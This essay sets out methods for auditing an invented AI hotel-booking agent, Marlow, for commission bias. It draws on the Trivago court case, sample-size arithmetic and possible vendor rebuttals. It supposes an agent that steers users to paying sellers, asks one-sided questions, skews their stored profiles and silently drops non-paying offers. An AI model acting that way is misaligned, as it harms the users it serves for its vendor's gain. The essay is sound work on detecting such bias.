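Facchini could change a founder's university and keep everything else the same. In a travel agent, the detail that matters is which sellers pay the vendor, and an outside auditor cannot change that. How much this limits the auditor depends on the fault she is looking for.

Marlow is an invented company whose AI agent books hotel rooms. Some sellers, both hotels and booking sites, pay Marlow a 12% commission, so it earns €18 on a €150 room. Other sellers pay nothing. Paying and non-paying sellers often offer the same room.

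Five faults could make the agent serve Marlow at its principals' expense. It might treat every paying seller's rooms as €15 cheaper than they are, whoever the principal is. It might do so only for principals it takes to be wealthy. It might ask about pools and breakfasts, where the paying hotels are strong, but never about street noise, where they are weak. It might record each stay at a paying hotel as a liking for that chain, so that the stored profile drifts over months. Or a filter might drop the non-paying sellers before the agent ranks anything.

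An auditor can demonstrate the flat tilt, the wealth tilt and the filter without knowing anyone's tastes. All three lead the agent to book the more expensive offer, and almost everyone would rather pay less for the same room on the same terms. One-sided questions and a drifting profile are errors about what a user wants, so to demonstrate those the auditor needs someone whose wishes she already knows.

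### Six methods against five faults

The table shows what each method would detect on its own. It assumes that the people using the method know which sellers pay Marlow, test the product that customers use, and have legal access to any data they need. "Detects" means that the method would give good evidence that the agent makes errors that harm its principals, and that these errors favour Marlow more than unbiased errors would. "Only if" means that the method cannot detect the fault unless the stated condition holds.

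| Method | Flat tilt | Tilt for the wealthy | One-sided questions | Drifting profile | Dropped options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona tests | Detects | Detects | Only if the personas care about what the agent leaves out | Only if the personas run for months | Only if the auditor finds the missing rooms herself |
| Donated records with re-asking | Only if she can estimate how unbiased errors would fall | Only if enough donors look wealthy to the agent | Only if donors see the facts the agent left out | Only if donors stated their wishes at the start | Only if the auditor finds the missing rooms herself |
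| Randomised experiments | Detects | Only if the results separate users by inferred wealth | Only if payment is assigned before the first question | Only if each user's assignment lasts for months | Only if payment is assigned before the search |
| Mandated audits | Only if the auditors treat the fault as a systemic risk | Only if they also compare rich and poor users | Cannot detect | Cannot detect | Only if the auditors treat the fault as a systemic risk |
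| Vetted access | Only if the data include commissions | Only if the data also include inferred wealth | Cannot detect | Cannot detect | Only if the logs keep the rejected rooms |
| Regulators' inspection | Detects | Detects | Only if an instruction or training target explains the questions | Only if the rule for writing memories favours paying sellers | Detects |

Marlow would dispute the first cell because a persona test cannot switch its commissions on and off, but the auditor can address this by choosing her cases. In half of them, the paying seller charges €12 more than the non-paying one for the same room, and in the other half €12 less. Booking the more expensive offer is always a mistake. A careless agent makes it equally often in both halves, so half its errors favour Marlow. The tilted agent books the paying seller even at €12 more, because it treats that room as €3 cheaper, and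 it rarely books the non-paying seller when that one charges more.

She can then measure the tilt in euros by collecting cases with gaps of €5, €10, €20 and €30 and finding where the agent stops choosing the paying seller. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) similarly expresses each marketing cue's effect on an AI shopping agent as the price premium it can offset. The paper warns that these figures also depend on the agent's price sensitivity, since even a weak cue can offset a large premium if price hardly affects the agent's choices. It also found that agents strongly favour options near the top of a list, so the auditor should check whether the paying sellers are simply listed first.

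Balanced cases also distinguish a bias toward sellers that pay commission from a tendency to choose more expensive options for wealthy users. Priyanshu and colleagues found that agents recommended more expensive flights to wealthy personas when nobody paid a commission. An agent with only that tendency would book the more expensive room for a wealthy persona whichever seller paid commission, whereas Marlow's would do so mainly when that room's seller paid.

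To detect one-sided questions, an auditor must give an invented user a wish that the agent never asks about, such as a quiet room. Invented users are better than real people for detecting drift because they cannot change their minds, so the agent must have caused any change in their profiles. But the agent may update a profile only after a completed stay, in which case an auditor who cancels every booking would see no drift. To detect dropped options, the auditor must separately search hotels' own sites and rival agents. Yao Liu's test of commission in sales messages compares two messages about the same package, so it does not measure how the agent selected that package.

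Donated records do not get an unconditional mark, because the auditor cannot control which bookings they contain. If most paying hotels in Lisbon are expensive, an even split is the wrong benchmark, and she needs to compare the agent's errors with those of a neutral model choosing among the same rooms. That model will probably spend more on wealthy donors too. Priyanshu and colleagues found that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash largely agreed on which wealthy personas should get the more expensive options, with a correlation of 0.84. The benchmark should include this shared tendency, because the auditor wants to measure what Marlow's agent adds to it.

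A randomised experiment can show that an agent chose wrongly for a user without asking her what she prefers. Suppose Marlow randomly decides which of two hotels pays it, and Ana's agent books hotel A when A pays and hotel B when B pays. Unless Ana likes the hotels equally, at least one of those bookings was wrong for her. If Marlow assigns the payments after the agent has finished asking questions, the experiment cannot reveal whether payment influenced the questions. The experimenters can rule out the possibility that the agent uses payment only to break ties by making the paying hotel slightly worse, for example by raising its price.

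Four cells are marked "cannot detect" because conversation logs and stored profiles, which mandated auditors can demand and vetted researchers can request, do not establish what a user wanted. Li's two headphone buyers left identical transcripts, although the purchase suited only one of them. A log can show that Ana's profile came to favour one hotel chain, but not whether Ana herself preferred it. Auditors could add personas, and researchers could survey the users behind the logs. Either addition would supply the missing wishes, and the company's data would supply the commissions and the rejected rooms.

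### What inspectors found at Trivago

Regulators' inspection gets its three plain "detects" partly because of a real case. Trivago, a hotel comparison site, displayed one offer for each hotel prominently, and booking sites paid it for every click. The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) sued it for misleading consumers. The Federal Court of Australia's *Trivago N.V. v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2020) describes what two computing experts, one for each side, learned from Trivago's code and data.

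The prominent offer was the cheapest in only 33.2% of listings. When it was more expensive, it earned Trivago more per click than the cheapest offer did in 95.9% of cases. Trivago also removed any offer whose payment fell below a confidential minimum, so some of the cheapest offers never appeared on the site. Marlow's fifth fault works the same way, and a customer comparing the visible offers could not have noticed it.

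Most of the overpayments were small. The prominent offer was within 1% of the lowest price in 63.1% of listings and more than 10% above it in roughly 12%. The 95.9% figure also needs careful interpretation, because a booking site that charges more for a room can afford to bid more for the click. The experts did not have to rely on that figure, since the code showed that the payment was an input to each offer's score.

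The experts still disagreed about how much the payment counted. The ACCC's expert studied which offers had won and put the payment's relative importance at 53–59%. Trivago's expert changed each input in turn, recorded whether the winner changed, and put the payment's importance at 34–45%, second to price. The trial judge found both estimates useful and did not need to choose between them, because the payment was very significant under either one.

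Marlow's agent may have no formula to read, since a language model can learn a tilt without anyone writing it down. Inspectors would have to work as Trivago's expert did, by altering the payment data on a copy of the agent and rerunning the bookings. This randomised experiment on real software can detect such a tilt. It is less useful for questions and memories, because inspectors would learn that payment changed the question but not which travellers were worse off as a result.

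The court upheld the finding that Trivago had misled consumers, and Trivago later had to pay A$44.7 million, according to the ACCC's *Trivago to pay $44.7 million in penalties for misleading consumers*. Because the offence was misleading people about the ranking, a regulator that found the same tilt at Marlow could have a weaker case if Marlow had promised nothing.

### How many decisions an audit needs

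If chance decides which of two comparable rooms pays Marlow, unbiased errors favour Marlow half the time. The auditor therefore counts errors and asks whether significantly more than half of them favour the vendor. Let p be the true share that do. The number of errors she needs is approximately:

n = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p × (1 − p)))² ÷ (p − 0.5)²

The 1.96 sets a two-sided 5% significance level, so an honest agent would fail the test, in one direction or the other, about one time in 20. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so the test would detect a tilt of the stated size four times out of five.

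| True share of errors favouring Marlow | Errors needed | Decisions, if 10% are errors | Decisions with ten per donor (× 1.9) | Donors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 85 | 850 | About 1,600 | About 160 |
| 55% | 780 | 7,800 | About 14,800 | About 1,480 |

The fourth column corrects for the similarity between decisions by the same donor. The standard correction is 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of decisions per donor and r is the correlation between those decisions. With ten decisions per donor and a correlation of 0.1, the correction is 1.9.

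That multiplier of 1.9 is conservative. Only errors enter this test, and a donor with ten decisions makes one error on average. If the errors are spread evenly among donors, the multiplier is nearer 1.1, and about 95 donors would be enough to detect the larger tilt. The full 1.9 applies if one donor in ten makes all the errors, perhaps because of a false memory. That donor's ten errors might also all favour the same hotel chain, which would push the correlation far above 0.1. At the extreme, the auditor would learn no more from them than from a single error.

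A university team could recruit 160 donors. Recruiting 1,480 would be much harder, given how many people dropped out of the 2025 Amazon experiment. An outsider relying on donors may therefore find a strong tilt but will probably miss a weak one, even though a weak tilt still matters when millions of people use the agent.

Persona tests need fewer decisions because the auditor can choose cases in which mistakes are likely. If the agent errs in 40% of close calls, finding 85 errors takes about 210 decisions instead of 850. But such a test measures the direction of errors in close calls, not how often ordinary travellers encounter them. Repeating one persona's request 50 times also gives much less information than making 50 different requests.

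A tilt that affects only some users is harder to detect when the auditor pools everyone's errors. Suppose a quarter of Marlow's principals look wealthy to the agent, and 65% of the errors it makes for them favour Marlow, compared with 50% for everyone else. If both groups have the same error rate, 53.75% of all errors favour Marlow, and the auditor would need about 1,390 errors to detect the tilt. If she tested only wealthy personas, 85 errors would be enough. To show that the agent treats the two groups differently, she would need about 170 errors from each.

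A very small sample can fail a significance test even when every case points the same way. In one of Yao Liu's comparisons, the commission-aware message and the plain description led to different decisions in only five cases, and in all five the sale followed the commission-aware message. Chance alone would produce a split that extreme, in either direction, 6.25% of the time, so the result could not have passed a test at the 5% level, although six out of six would have.

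Counting directions also ignores amounts, so the auditor should calculate the average excess gain in euros as well. A few large bookings can make that average much less certain than the count.

### Substitutes for random payments

These calculations assume random payments, but Marlow's commissions are set in private contracts that no outsider can randomize. Researchers can randomize payments only in markets they have built. Salvi and colleagues chose their sponsored books at random. The simulated shops in *CAVEAT* promote a random set of products that never includes the best one for the shopper. That design measures how much steering harms shoppers when the shop's interests conflict with theirs, but not how often those interests conflict. An auditor cannot learn from either experiment how a particular vendor's real contracts affect its customers.

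Published commission rates are the simplest substitute. The Danish Competition and Consumer Authority's *Do Ranking Boosts Harm Consumers and Competition?* (2023) studied a large travel site where hotels could buy a higher position, called a boost, and customers could see which hotels had bought one. The authority's software ran 785 searches across 68 cities in autumn 2020 and collected 443,232 listings. About 37% of the hotels had a permanent boost, but 85.5% of first-page listings did.

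The authority estimated that a permanent boost moved an average hotel in a large city up from 397th to 257th place. The site advertised this boost for an extra 3 percentage points of commission. An auditor with similar figures for Marlow could compare paying and non-paying hotels of the same price and quality without seeing a contract.

However, hotels do not receive boosts at random. The Danish site sold permanent boosts only to hotels with a certain review score, and hotels with more reviews and higher prices were more likely to have them. The authority adjusted for such differences but could not see clicks, complaints or refunds, so it acknowledges that its estimates may be biased. Its software also browsed without cookies, so it could not have detected a tilt aimed at wealthy customers.

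The auditor can partly solve this problem by comparing the same hotel before and after its commission changes. The Danish site also sold temporary boosts that hotels could turn on and off. But a hotel may buy a boost in the same week it cuts prices to fill empty rooms, so the agent might be responding to the price.

An auditor could avoid this by recruiting hotels that agree to toss a coin each week to decide whether to buy the boost. If Marlow sold such boosts, this would come close to randomising a real payment without Marlow's help. The hotels would have to give up some control over their marketing, and their contracts would have to allow it. The method also works only for payments that a seller can turn on and off on its own, so it would not work for a negotiated commission.

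Prices on other sites can point to a tilt even when the auditor doesn't know the commission rates. *Rankings of Online Travel Agents, Channel Pricing, and Consumer Protection* found that travel sites ranked a hotel higher when it charged more on other channels. This fits the theory that the sites punish hotels for undercutting them. The evidence is indirect, since a popular hotel might both rank well and have no need to discount elsewhere. If Marlow's auditor found the same pattern, it would be a good reason to look for dropped options.

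The vendor's own experiments are the best substitute, if a regulator approves a vetted researcher's request for them. Marlow may have tested a version of the agent that gives commission more weight on a random 5% of accounts. But companies usually judge such tests by sales, and Yao Liu points out that steering travellers to worse hotels that pay more commission can raise sales as much as finding them better ones. The researcher should also ask for the offers available at the time of each booking. She can then count how often each version booked a room that another seller offered for less, without surveying anyone.

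She can get results only from experiments that Marlow has run. If Marlow never varied the weight of commission, it can truthfully reply that the data do not exist.

### Testing the vendor's replies

Suppose the auditor examines 900 bookings and finds 90 errors, 60 of which favour Marlow. If unbiased errors are equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would occur in about two of every thousand such audits. Marlow will not argue that the result was luck, since it has three better replies, each of which could be true.

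Marlow's best reply is that the paid option is better. The paying seller may have charged €12 more but offered free cancellation, in which case the auditor counted good choices as errors. Trivago made this argument in court. Its expert searched for one-night stays in four Australian cities on three days and found 85 hotels whose prominent offer cost at least 1% more than the cheapest one displayed. In 87% of cases, the two offers differed in something other than price, and where the differences were statistically significant, they favoured the prominent offer.

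Trivago's software did not use those features when it chose the offer. The expert therefore inferred that the payments carried hidden information about quality, because a booking site will pay more for a click when its visitors tend to book. That could be true in some markets, but neither the trial judge nor the appeal court accepted the argument. Neither expert knew how the booking sites set their bids. This expert also had not estimated what the extra features were worth to travellers, and his comparison left out the offers that Trivago had filtered out.

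Those gaps show what evidence Marlow would need. The auditor can ask donors what free cancellation is worth to them on that trip. If a donor says €20, the agent was right to pay €12 more, and the auditor should remove the case from her list of errors. If the donor says €4, the donor's regret is €8. Marlow can also rerun the bookings without the commission data to check whether the agent still chooses the paying sellers, as it would if it had chosen them on merit.

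Marlow could also say that its users changed their minds. A traveller who wanted quiet hotels in January may want lively ones by June, and people asked twice often give different answers for no particular reason. To get a baseline for this, the auditor can ask donors to reconsider hotels they booked without the agent, then compare how often they reject those with how often they reject the agent's bookings. If they reject 18% of the agent's bookings and 7% of their own, ordinary inconsistency could explain 7 points but not the other 11. The search group served as a similar baseline in the bookshop experiment.

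The baseline does not show whether a taste changed for good reasons, since someone who stays at a paying chain six times may really come to like it. The auditor can check dates, because a taste that appeared before the first stay cannot have come from the stays. She can also run personas with the donors' starting wishes and sequence of bookings. If the personas' stored profiles drift towards the paying chain as far as the donors' profiles do, the agent would have recorded the change whether or not anyone's taste had changed.

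The last reply is that the errors are unintentional. Price inspectors have had to judge this for decades, since a checkout may charge the wrong price by accident. *Price Check II*, a US survey of 107,096 items, found that one in 30 had the wrong price and that half of these errors were overcharges and half were undercharges. Shops gain from overcharging, so an even split among some 3,500 errors suggests that a business's mistakes may not favor it even when it has a motive to make them do so.

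US inspectors test for this by comparing overcharges with undercharges. *Examination Procedure for Price Verification* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, says that overcharges should not exceed undercharges in large samples, and that a ratio of two or three to one may indicate systematic problems. It applies the test once there are at least ten errors. A high ratio is a warning sign, but it doesn't prove a problem. In one of the procedure's examples, a store has eight overcharges and four undercharges, yet an honest store with 12 errors would have at least eight overcharges about 19% of the time. Marlow's 90 errors split 60 to 30, which is the same ratio, but they are far stronger evidence because there are more of them.

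An even split is the right standard for Marlow only in cases that the auditor balanced or that were assigned at random. For ordinary bookings, the benchmark is the neutral model's errors.

"Honest" may also mean only that nobody at Marlow intended the tilt, but the tilt would still exist. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) describes how a platform could learn by trial and error that ranking high-bidding sellers first earns it more. This works because AI shopping agents favour the first options they see, but the platform doesn't need to understand that. Marlow's agent could pick up a tilt this way from a booking site it searches. To check, inspectors could give the agent the same offers in random order and see whether the paying sellers lose their advantage.

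Marlow's repair records would help test its good faith. NIST's procedure allows inspectors to consider how long a store takes to correct its errors when they decide on enforcement. Suppose Marlow fixed mistakes within a week when they cost it commission, but left them for three months when they earned it commission. The mistakes might have been honest at first, but Marlow would have to explain why it took longer to fix the profitable ones.
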